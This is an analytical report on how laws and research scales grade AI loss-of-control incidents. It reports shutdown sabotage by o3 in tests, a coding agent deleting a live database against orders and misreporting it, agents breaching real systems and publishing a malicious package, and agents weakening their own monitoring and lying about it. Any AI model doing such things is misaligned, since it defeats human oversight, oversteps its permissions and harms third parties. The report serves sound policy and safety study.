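A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade control. These thresholds mainly determine what developers have to plan for. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains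 how they assess and reduce such risks.

The two sets of thresholds produce some odd results together. If a model escapes control and breaks one warehouse worker's arm, the developer has to report it, even if the model steals nothing. But if a model evades its developer and steals $900 million from banks without injuring anyone, the developer has to report it only if the deception rule applies, because the theft falls short of $1 billion.

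According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to the bill's opponents partly by limiting certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This limit is easier to apply, because a company can usually tell whether anyone got hurt, while people can argue for months about whether anyone nearly did. But it removed the incidents that would have given the state its earliest warnings. Another amendment excludes falls in share value from property damage, so a repeat of the 2010 flash crash would not reach the $1 billion threshold through lost share value alone.

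Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover an escaped model that might soon kill someone but hasn't yet injured or deceived anyone.

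From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report anonymized, aggregated information every year about the incidents it has reviewed. Outsiders will be able to see whether the total is rising, but they won't be able to regrade an incident if they disagree with how the state or the company classified it.

California's technology department will also advise each year on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. This matters because developers may come to need less computing power to train a dangerous model, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. The review doesn't cover the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Unless legislators amend the law, inflation will slowly lower the real value of the $1 billion threshold, as it did with FEMA's $1 million minimum.

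### The EU's four kinds of serious incident

The EU's AI Act sets no sum of money for incidents. It defines a serious incident by its outcome, and OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarizes the possibilities:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

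One death is enough to meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, and whether the other outcomes meet it depends on what "serious" means. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident is very similar. Perset and Aranda included the proposed EU definition in an annex to their OECD paper, so the OECD seems to have taken the middle level of its scale from the EU and the top level from the UN.

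Read literally, the word "irreversible" would exclude a week-long blackout in a large city from the infrastructure rule, because the power comes back. The blackout would probably still count because of the harm to people's health or to property, but the developer would then have more time to report it. DHS, by contrast, counted an attack on the grid as a national-level event after three hours without power in one metropolitan area.

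The Act has separate reporting duties for two groups of companies. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission explained the Article 73 duty and requested comments in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (September 26, 2025). The draft guidance does not cover the general-purpose models, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. It is therefore of limited help with loss of control, which mostly concerns those models.

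In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This will presumably delay most reports under Article 73 too.

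The Commission published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models on November 4, 2025. Its fields follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident.

The Code's most useful addition for loss of control is the serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. A developer must report such a breach within five days, even if it has harmed no one. California requires a report of the same event only if it leads to serious enough harm or if the model deceived its developer. But the Code is voluntary, so a company that hasn't signed it could argue that it only has to report the Act's four outcomes.

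According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer must follow its first report with an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after the resolution. If nobody could stop a model, its developer would therefore have to keep sending updates indefinitely. The number of updates would roughly show how long the incident had lasted, and none of the American laws provides for such a record. Developers may also report several similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one, so a count of reports may understate the number of incidents.

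### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's, and both take effect on January 1, 2027.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the incidents that developers must report include loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, and deceptive behavior such as subverting the developer's monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amendments align the act with California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original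 article and replaces it with a new one.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defines catastrophic risk as California's law does, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the law as largely modeled on the other two, and as the first state AI law to require independent audits. The requirements for audits and published safety frameworks take effect on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

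The state laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report an incident. New York gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois also gives them 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. California gives them 15 days. A company that has to report in all three states will probably work to the shortest deadline.

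Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to one standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and sees them as a de facto national standard, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats New York's as another unique state standard, at odds with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. The first view is more accurate for comparing incidents, because the states use much the same categories and differ more on when reports are due.

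### Did the figures come from disaster practice?

There is no sign that the law's thresholds came from disaster classification. The $1 billion figure matches the SNRA's threshold for attacks on data and the minimum for the list of US weather disasters, but it is also an obvious round number. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names three influences on the bill: an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the EU's AI Act, and a report by a state working group. In discussing the bill's scope, the committee argues that the three kinds of conduct matter because each once required an expert. It doesn't explain why the line is at 50 people or $1 billion, and it cites no disaster database or emergency rule. The law's own findings don't explain the thresholds or cite such sources either.

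Successive drafts suggest that legislators were willing to bargain over the number of people but not the sum of money. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. By September the death threshold had halved to 50, while the $1 billion threshold had stayed the same. A different Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets "critical harm" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion.

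A threshold can work without a rigorous basis, and FEMA's threshold of one dollar per resident had little scientific basis. But FEMA could describe it as a reasonable share of personal income, so later critics could check it against incomes. Nobody can say whether $1 billion has become too high or too low for AI without knowing what it was supposed to represent.

California and Illinois will have developers send their reports to the disaster agencies that deal with wildfires and floods. In Illinois, the reports will also go to the attorney general. These agencies know how to coordinate an emergency response, but officials used to counting damaged houses may find it hard to judge whether a model's deception "materially" increased a risk.

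The EU's AI Act has no "disaster" category, but disaster classification may influence EU rules later and indirectly. According to A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance is meant to align with the OECD's incident monitoring. The OECD took its definition of an AI disaster from the UN's wording.

### Warning levels from laboratory to emergency

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale that starts well before anyone gets hurt. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven kinds of behavior that could signal a loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behavior. The scale has five warning levels above a baseline of zero, based on how far these behaviors have spread.

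| Level | Where the behavior appears | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | Nowhere | None |
| 1, Low | Only in research or controlled tests | None |
| 2, Medium | Isolated cases in real use | Several research findings on the same behavior |
| 3, High | A consistent pattern across deployments | Two or more behaviors in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4, Severe | Widespread in real use | Three or more behaviors in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
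| 5, Emergency | Control mechanisms have failed | Corrective measures don't work, and there is harm at scale |

This is a warning system that grades the general situation, so a single incident may raise the level without receiving a grade of its own. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based it on Britain's terrorism levels, the US military's DEFCON system, WHO's pandemic phases and the US cyber schema, but none of these systems supplied a threshold in deaths or money.

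The schema's early levels are its best feature. In one cited experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. No law discussed here would clearly require a report of that, because it happened in a test and hurt nobody, but under the schema it puts the world at Level 1 or higher. The schema also marks a point beyond which nobody can return a system to a safe state without destructive measures.

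However, the levels are hard to apply consistently. Suppose one company's agent lies to its operator, gives itself extra permissions and blocks an attempt to switch it off, and nothing similar has happened anywhere else. The incident belongs at Level 2 as an isolated case in real use, but it may belong at Level 4 because it involves three behaviors at once. The schema joins its conditions with semicolons and "and/or", so two careful readers could assign it different levels.

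The seven behaviors also cover some ordinary failures that most people would not call a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code as an example of pursuing the wrong goal, and cite an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. If insecure code counts, the behavior is already widespread in real use, which seems to meet the description of Level 4.

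The three researchers decline to say which level the world had reached by February 2026, but they write that all seven behaviors have appeared in experiments, academic research and real deployments. They define Level 1 as behavior confined to research, so the appearances in real deployments rule it out.

Another problem is that the levels depend on how many cases people find, with no adjustment for how many AI systems are in use. If companies deploy ten times as many agents and the agents misbehave at the same rate, the level could rise. That may be right for a warning system, because more cases mean more danger, but a higher level would not by itself show that the systems had become worse. There is also no rule for when to lower the level.

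### Five levels of harm

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades individual incidents and measures only harm. It takes cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and rates each one in 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The five levels run from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, damage to people's ability to know what is true, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

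A survey of 272 experts used a numerical version of the scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this version as an adaptation of earlier work. The research group MIT FutureTech has published the full table for ten categories, three of which are easy to compare with disaster thresholds.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
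| 1, Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2, Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people |
| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people |
| 4, Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
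| 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance or a global loss of privacy |

An incident moves up a level when its harm passes the next threshold. For money, each level from Minor to Severe is 100 times as wide as the one before. Severe ends at $10 billion and Catastrophic begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The fourth level also covers a very wide range of deaths, so a plane crash that kills 150 people gets the same level as an epidemic that kills 900,000.

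The ratio of dollars to deaths also changes between levels. The third level ends at 99 deaths or $100 million, about $1 million per death, while the fourth ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. Mylius, who built the original tool, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a given level means the same thing in different categories. But experts in the survey were told to use the highest level when a risk involved several kinds of harm. That instruction makes sense only if a level 4 financial loss is worse than a level 3 death toll, and an investment fund losing $150 million is surely not worse than 90 people being killed.

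*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyzes 1,498 incidents from the tracker, points out that the levels aren't equal steps. They rank incidents without showing how much worse one level is than the next. Reporting how many incidents reached Level 3 in a year is therefore fine, but an average severity of 2.4 means very little.

A language model rates the incidents, so the whole database can be regraded whenever someone improves the scale. In the original tool, one step summarized the reports and identified the harms. A separate step then rated the harms without the reports' commentary, which had led to errors. In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents might be rated one or two levels away from a human's rating. MIT now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is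 encouraging, though it also shows that experts disagree. In the financial category, an error of two levels can mean that a $50,000 loss is rated as one of more than $100 million.

For loss of control, the main weakness of the tracker's scale is that it has no category for control. A model that copied itself around the world without hurting anyone would be Negligible in every category, as would a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong opening hours. An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database gives a near miss the same grade as an event that happened. If an AI agent switched off the ventilators in a hospital ward and nurses restarted them just before several patients would have died, the incident would be Severe on the older scale, while its rating in the tracker would depend only on actual injuries, if there were any.

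The older rule covers more of the incidents that matter for loss of control, but somebody has to judge how close each near miss came to causing harm. It also counts near misses together with actual harm, so a year with six Severe incidents might have had many deaths or none. Recording actual and potential harm in separate columns would avoid the second problem.

### Grading by the response

Gruetzemacher's framework, from the Transformative Futures Institute, sorts incidents into three response classes by the restrictions they require. An incident rises above Class 0 when responders have to disrupt more than about one datacenter, and reaches Class 2 when they need a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure.

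When a system is deliberately working against people, the appropriate response depends on how capable it is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. For accidents, such as trading systems that trigger each other, the response depends on how embedded the systems are, how tightly they are linked, and how fast events are moving. Neither set of factors includes harm. One scenario is a "self-exfiltration window", in which a highly capable system has just escaped but still relies on computers that responders can identify. Responders have little time, even though the system may have done no damage.

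That makes the framework a better guide to urgency than a count of injuries. It is also somewhat circular, because if Class 1 means that an incident merits shutting down part of a network, the class can't help anyone decide whether to shut it down. The decision depends mainly on judging capability, speed and entrenchment, and Gruetzemacher gives no measurements for these. He accepts that the lines between the classes are "grey".

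Class 0 also fits awkwardly with his narrow definition of loss of control, because the class includes events that developers can easily stop without outside help.

He expects few incidents just above Class 0, because an AI system that has spread beyond one datacenter has probably spread to many. An incident could therefore go straight from a local problem to a national one. If he is right, a scale with many grades in the middle would add little for responders. He borrowed ways of responding from nuclear escalation ladders, automatic halts in stock trading and emergency reactor shutdowns, but he took no thresholds for deaths or money from them.

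The table compares the laws and scales. New York and Illinois share a row because both largely follow California.

| Law or scale | What it measures | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm and deception | One bodily injury from a loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk |
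| New York and Illinois | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | New York includes deceptive behavior |
| EU AI Act | Harm, including to rights | Serious harm to one person's health, or a violation of fundamental rights | No higher grade | Not included unless they violate rights |
| EU Code of Practice | Harm and security breaches | As in the Act, or a serious cybersecurity breach | No higher grade | Includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage |
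| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Behavior and its spread, with harm at the top | Behavior seen only in research | Failed controls and harm at scale | Can reach at least Level 3 |
| MIT harm scale | Harm | No harm, or a loss under $10,000 | More than 1 million deaths, or at least $100 billion | Negligible |
| Gruetzemacher | The response an incident calls for | Measures affecting at most one datacenter | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Graded by capability, speed and entrenchment |

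## How would real incidents be graded under these rules?

In four AI incidents from 2025 and 2026, an agent did something its operators did not want, and as far as anyone knows nobody was hurt. Rules based on losses put all four in the lowest class or leave them out. The same rules give higher grades to the flash crash of 2010 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, two large failures in which nobody lost control of an AI system. Grading by the number of safeguards that failed distinguishes better between the AI incidents, but outsiders rarely have enough information to count them.

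### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. By his account, it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and then told him that nobody could restore the data. That was wrong, and Lemkin got the data back.

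The deletion probably took seconds, so nobody had a chance to stop it. The known harm is some lost work for one customer and embarrassment for Replit, and nobody has estimated the cost of either. It is unclear why the agent ignored its instructions. Of the four incidents, this is the closest to an ordinary software fault, and Stix and colleagues use a case like it as an example of a Deviation.

### The Medicare portal

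The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is better documented, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried to reach private data at another health agency and failed. It then gained access to the portal.

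OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. By that account, the number of people affected is zero. But this is OpenAI's own account, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported a possible compromise of three other government systems.

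There is no sign that anyone stopped the agent. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of old runs, and it emailed Services Australia on September 10. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. By September 24 the government had made the breach public, as Coker reported.

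It is hard to say how long this incident lasted. The agent gained access between about four and five in the morning, so the break-in itself may have taken an hour or less. OpenAI may not have known about it for 54 days, and it took 83 days to tell the victim. A register with a single duration column would have to pick one of these figures, and the largest is about 2,000 times the smallest.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

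Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins on July 30, and the company added a fourth on September 9. All four happened during hacking exercises that the same testing partner had built and that should not have been connected to the internet.

| Model | What it did | Known harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took over a machine belonging to a third party | Changed settings and read one person's personal information | The run used up its computing allowance |
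| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Downloaded data on 433 users and probably deleted one account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Unauthorized access, extent unclear | The model recognized that its target was real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository | 15 systems ran the package, and the model entered a security company's database | The repository removed the package within an hour; what ended the run is unclear |

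Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic began checking its old runs on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and found the first three incidents the next day. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but became known only in August. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The victims' names and costs are still not public.

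The Opus 4.6 incident is an unusual kind of loss of control because the model was not resisting being stopped. It had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times, and the run continued only because of a fault in the test software.

The research model stopped by itself, but that was probably luck. When Anthropic reran the episode from shortly before the model stopped, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. Nobody can rerun a flood or a reactor fault to see how often it would have ended worse. AI near misses are easier to grade in this respect, provided that the developer keeps the model and the records and is willing to rerun the episode.

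Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and had acted recklessly. Anyone keeping a register of incidents sorted by cause would have had to reclassify all three after six weeks, much as Japan's regulator had to revise its ratings for Fukushima.

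The incidents are hard to count and to date. The count could be seven, four or one, depending on whether it is of runs, sets of victims or testing partners. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) covers only the Mythos 5 case. The other break-ins have their own entries, with the four Opus 4.7 runs sharing one. Incident 1628 is dated July 30, the day of the disclosure, because Anthropic did not say when the break-in happened. A plot of such dates would show a burst of incidents in July 2026 that partly reflects when Anthropic disclosed them.

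### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

ABC News reported two cases that OpenAI described on October 20 (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

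There is no known victim. It is unclear how long the monitoring stayed weak, how OpenAI restored it and what the agents did in the meantime. That last question may be hard for anyone to answer, because the agents had weakened the monitoring that would normally show what they did.

### Two failures for comparison

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses two earlier failures that spread quickly through linked systems. One was the flash crash of May 2010, which erased nearly $1 trillion of share value within 15 minutes. It began when one large sell order set off a cascade among trading programs with similar strategies. Prices stabilized after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading and had largely recovered by the end of the day. Nobody was physically hurt, and experts still disagree about who or what was to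 blame.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The event had low persistence, because CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a long recovery, because staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. The worldwide cost is unknown.

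### Five rules, six events

The table applies five rules to all six events. It treats the flash crash and the CrowdStrike outage as if a frontier AI model had caused them, since the AI laws would not otherwise apply. A question mark means the answer depends on missing facts or a disputable reading of the rule.

| Event | EM-DAT | $1.4 billion threshold | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Lost safeguards, by the nuclear scale's logic |
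|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Not listed | Below | Not reportable | Not serious | Level 1 (?) |
| Medicare breach | Not listed | Below | Not reportable | Not serious (?) | Level 2 or 3 (?) |
| Claude break-ins | Not listed | Below | Not reportable | Serious (?) | Level 3 (?) |
| Weakened monitoring | Not listed | Below | Reportable (?) | Not serious | Level 0 to 3 (?) |
| Flash crash | Not listed | Above (?) | Not reportable | Not serious (?) | Level 3 (?) |
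| CrowdStrike outage | Listed (?) | Above | Reportable (?) | Serious (?) | Level 3 (?) |

None of the AI incidents would qualify for EM-DAT. None is known to have harmed enough people, and no government declared an emergency, though Australia set up a taskforce. The CrowdStrike outage might qualify on a technicality, because the mayor of Portland, Oregon, declared a city emergency over it.

The AI incidents are also far below the dollar threshold. For the Opus 4.7 break-in to reach $1.4 billion, the harm would have to average more than $3.2 million for each of the 433 users. For the Mythos 5 package, it would have to average about $93 million for each of the 15 systems. Better cost estimates are therefore very unlikely to change the result. The CrowdStrike outage scores 66 for both severity and persistence on Apollo Research's scale, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more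 than an hour. This isn't a misclassification, because Stix and colleagues did not design the scale for events without AI. But the persistence score is as misleading as the flash crash's.

California's law took effect in January 2026, after the database deletion, and the models in the later incidents may not all have been large enough to fall under it. Even if the law had covered all four AI incidents, nobody would have had to report three of them, because they involved no injury, no billion-dollar loss and no known deception of the developer. In the fourth, an agent weakened its developer's monitoring and then lied about it, which seems to fit the law's deception rule. However, the rule requires that the deception serve to subvert the controls, and a false denial afterward might not. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute by citing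 the "benign" explanation.

The Opus 4.7 break-in is the hardest case to grade under the EU AI Act because it involved personal data. If some of the 433 users live in the EU, the break-in may have infringed obligations that protect their fundamental rights, and it could count as serious even without physical harm. Outsiders can't check this while the company is anonymous. The CrowdStrike outage was reversible, but the disruption to hospitals and businesses could still count as serious harm to health or property.

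A low rating seems right for the database deletion under the nuclear scale's logic, because it could have destroyed only one company's records and there was a way to restore them. In the Claude break-ins, the models' separation from the internet had failed, they ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public products, and nobody was checking the logs in real time. The only safeguards left in the Mythos 5 case were the repository's security checks and whatever restraint the model had. A malicious package that stayed up for a week could have reached far more than 15 systems. With one safeguard left, or none, the rating is Level 3 if the worst possible outcome was severe enough.

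Anthropic later tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when researchers withheld the model's reasoning from it, which suggests that a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning is not a fully independent safeguard.

The other two ratings are mostly guesses. In the Medicare portal case, it is unclear what separated the agent from patient records. In the weakened monitoring case, only OpenAI can know how many other safeguards were working. The nuclear scale would first rate the flash crash and the CrowdStrike outage by the damage they did, but both also had few safeguards left.

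Loss-based rules therefore place all four AI incidents at the bottom, with one possible exception under the EU's rule on rights. The incidents did little harm, but a scale that gives the same grade to a database its owner got back and to a malicious program on 15 strangers' computers does little to distinguish between incidents. Under EM-DAT's criteria or the dollar threshold, none of the AI incidents on this list would count in either 2025 or 2026.

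A scale with lower thresholds does a little better. On the MIT harm scale, the data on 433 people would make the Opus 4.7 break-in at least Level 2 for privacy. The Medicare breach would stay at Level 1 if OpenAI is right that the agent saw no personal data. The weakened monitoring would also be Level 1, regardless of how much control OpenAI had lost.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested a set of rules for a different decision, which is whether an AI incident needs an international response. They considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight. They rejected economic impact as a separate criterion because it would exclude harm that isn't financial, and they rejected intent because responders rarely know it early on. Responders go through the eight in order:

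1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? The triggers are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the uncontained escape or theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's lack of confirmed ability to intervene in a system or shut it down.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, responders add up the harm from the related incidents.
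5. Has any recognized kind of harm reached Level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale?
6. Does stopping the spread, or responding to it, take international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries?
8. Did a near miss or hazard reveal weak controls that other developers or countries may share?

Responders escalate an incident if the answer to the third, fifth or seventh question is yes, and they do the same for most kinds of cross-border spread under the sixth. A yes to the eighth leads only to an alert, which offers other countries information or support. Responders discard everything else. The third criterion doesn't require any harm because, as Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, there is little time to intervene and no single party can see the whole path from event to consequences.

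The team then took ten documented incidents through the questions. Five escalated, two led to alerts and three were dead ends.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure in several countries |
| Grok users made sexualized images of real people, including children | Escalate | Spread across at least 12 jurisdictions |
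| An AI agent platform left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border spread and irreversible harm |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
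| OpenAI did not warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A Russian network planted false stories in AI training data | Escalate | Severe harm |

Gomez and colleagues label only one of the ten incidents as loss of control, the attack on the software maintainer. In February 2026 a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

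The team answered no to the third question because the agent had stayed within its software environment and the developer could still intervene. They rated the harm Level 2 or 3, and it affected one person in one country. The incident therefore reached the last question, which led to an alert because retaliation against human oversight could cause severe harm if many agents did it.

An alert seems about right for one hostile blog post, but the third question, read literally, would have triggered an international mobilization. It covers a developer without *confirmed* ability to intervene, and nobody could have confirmed what an unidentified developer was able to do. This criterion makes sense for a powerful model that is copying itself, but it is far too sensitive for a minor agent with an anonymous owner. It should include some measure of what the system could do.

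The Medicare breach would probably lead to an alert too. The known harm is small and limited to one country, but access to the patient records of a national health scheme would have been severe, and other developers' agents might do the same. Whether it would escalate immediately depends, again, on the third question. OpenAI could presumably have shut the agent down at any moment if it had known there was a reason to.

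### Four layers of irreversibility

For the seventh criterion, Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers, each of which depends on the one before.

| Layer | Question | How soon responders can usually tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process containment | Can anyone halt the process that is doing harm? | Hours |
| 2. Control restoration | Can the responsible party direct, modify or shut down the system again? | Days to weeks |
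| 3. Technical restoration | Can anyone recover the earlier state of the models, data and systems? | Weeks to months |
| 4. Societal restoration | Can institutions, markets and public trust recover? | Possibly years |

Each layer gets a value *D* between 0 (fully reversible) and 1 (permanent). Since nobody knows *D* at the start, responders begin with the highest value that fits the first reports and lower it as they learn more. This follows an argument from environmental economics that when a loss may be permanent and its size is uncertain, it is worth giving up something now to keep options open until better information arrives.

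Suppose an AI agent scrambles a hospital's records and puts a copy of itself on a server nobody can find. The hospital disconnects its network and the damage stops, so *D* is near 0 for the first layer. Nobody can shut down the copy, so *D* is 1 for the second. These scores separate containment from control more clearly than any disaster convention does. But the framework also sets *D* to 1 for the third and fourth layers whenever control is permanently lost, so the hospital's records would count as unrecoverable even if staff restored them from a backup that afternoon.

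The team also gives a formula for the overall damage, as background for regulators and not for use during an emergency:

*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

*C* is the cost per affected person or organization, *N* is the number affected, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal. If an incident costs 500 people $1,000 each, a fifth of the damage is permanent, and the new normal costs $50,000 to reach, the total is $150,000. When *D* is 0, even a large loss counts only for what it costs to recover. Most of the flash crash losses were reversible in this way, but the crash scores 81 on Apollo Research's scale, so the two methods give nearly opposite results.

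### Why incidents go unnoticed

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with California's law and the EU's rules and found three design patterns that could lead regulators to miss incidents. Their shorter paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds a fourth.

Some rules require confirmed harm, but a developer may be the first to see that a model's weights have escaped and still be unable to see what happens to them afterward. Likewise, in the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic had the logs, but most of the victims, who could have measured the damage, didn't know there was any. Developers also have the least incentive to report, which the team takes as an argument for mandatory reporting.

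Another pattern is judging each incident alone. The team would instead combine incidents with the same technical cause if they happen within about 30 days of each other, or 60 to 90 days for looser connections such as similar behavior in different models. These windows look too short. The January break-in by Opus 4.6 and the earliest of the other three, in April, both came from environments that the same partner had wrongly left connected to the internet. They were at least two months apart, so the 30-day window would not connect them, though the six-month window in the EU's financial rules would.

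Some thresholds are legal terms that nobody can test quickly. The team cites the EU's clause on infringing fundamental rights, which is also why the Opus 4.7 break-in is so hard to classify. They recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance.

The fourth pattern is looking only for separate events when the harm is ongoing. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of conditions such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This didn't begin on any particular day, so no single event would trigger a report. The proposed remedy is to set a normal level and report increases above it, but nobody has agreed on that level yet, so each developer in effect chooses its own.

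### How much can ten cases prove?

Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, picked the incidents and did the scoring, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers. They chose the incidents to cover different types of risk, so the result of five escalations out of ten can't be used to estimate how often real incidents would escalate. There are also slightly fewer than ten separate incidents, because the planted stories are part of the Russian influence campaign.

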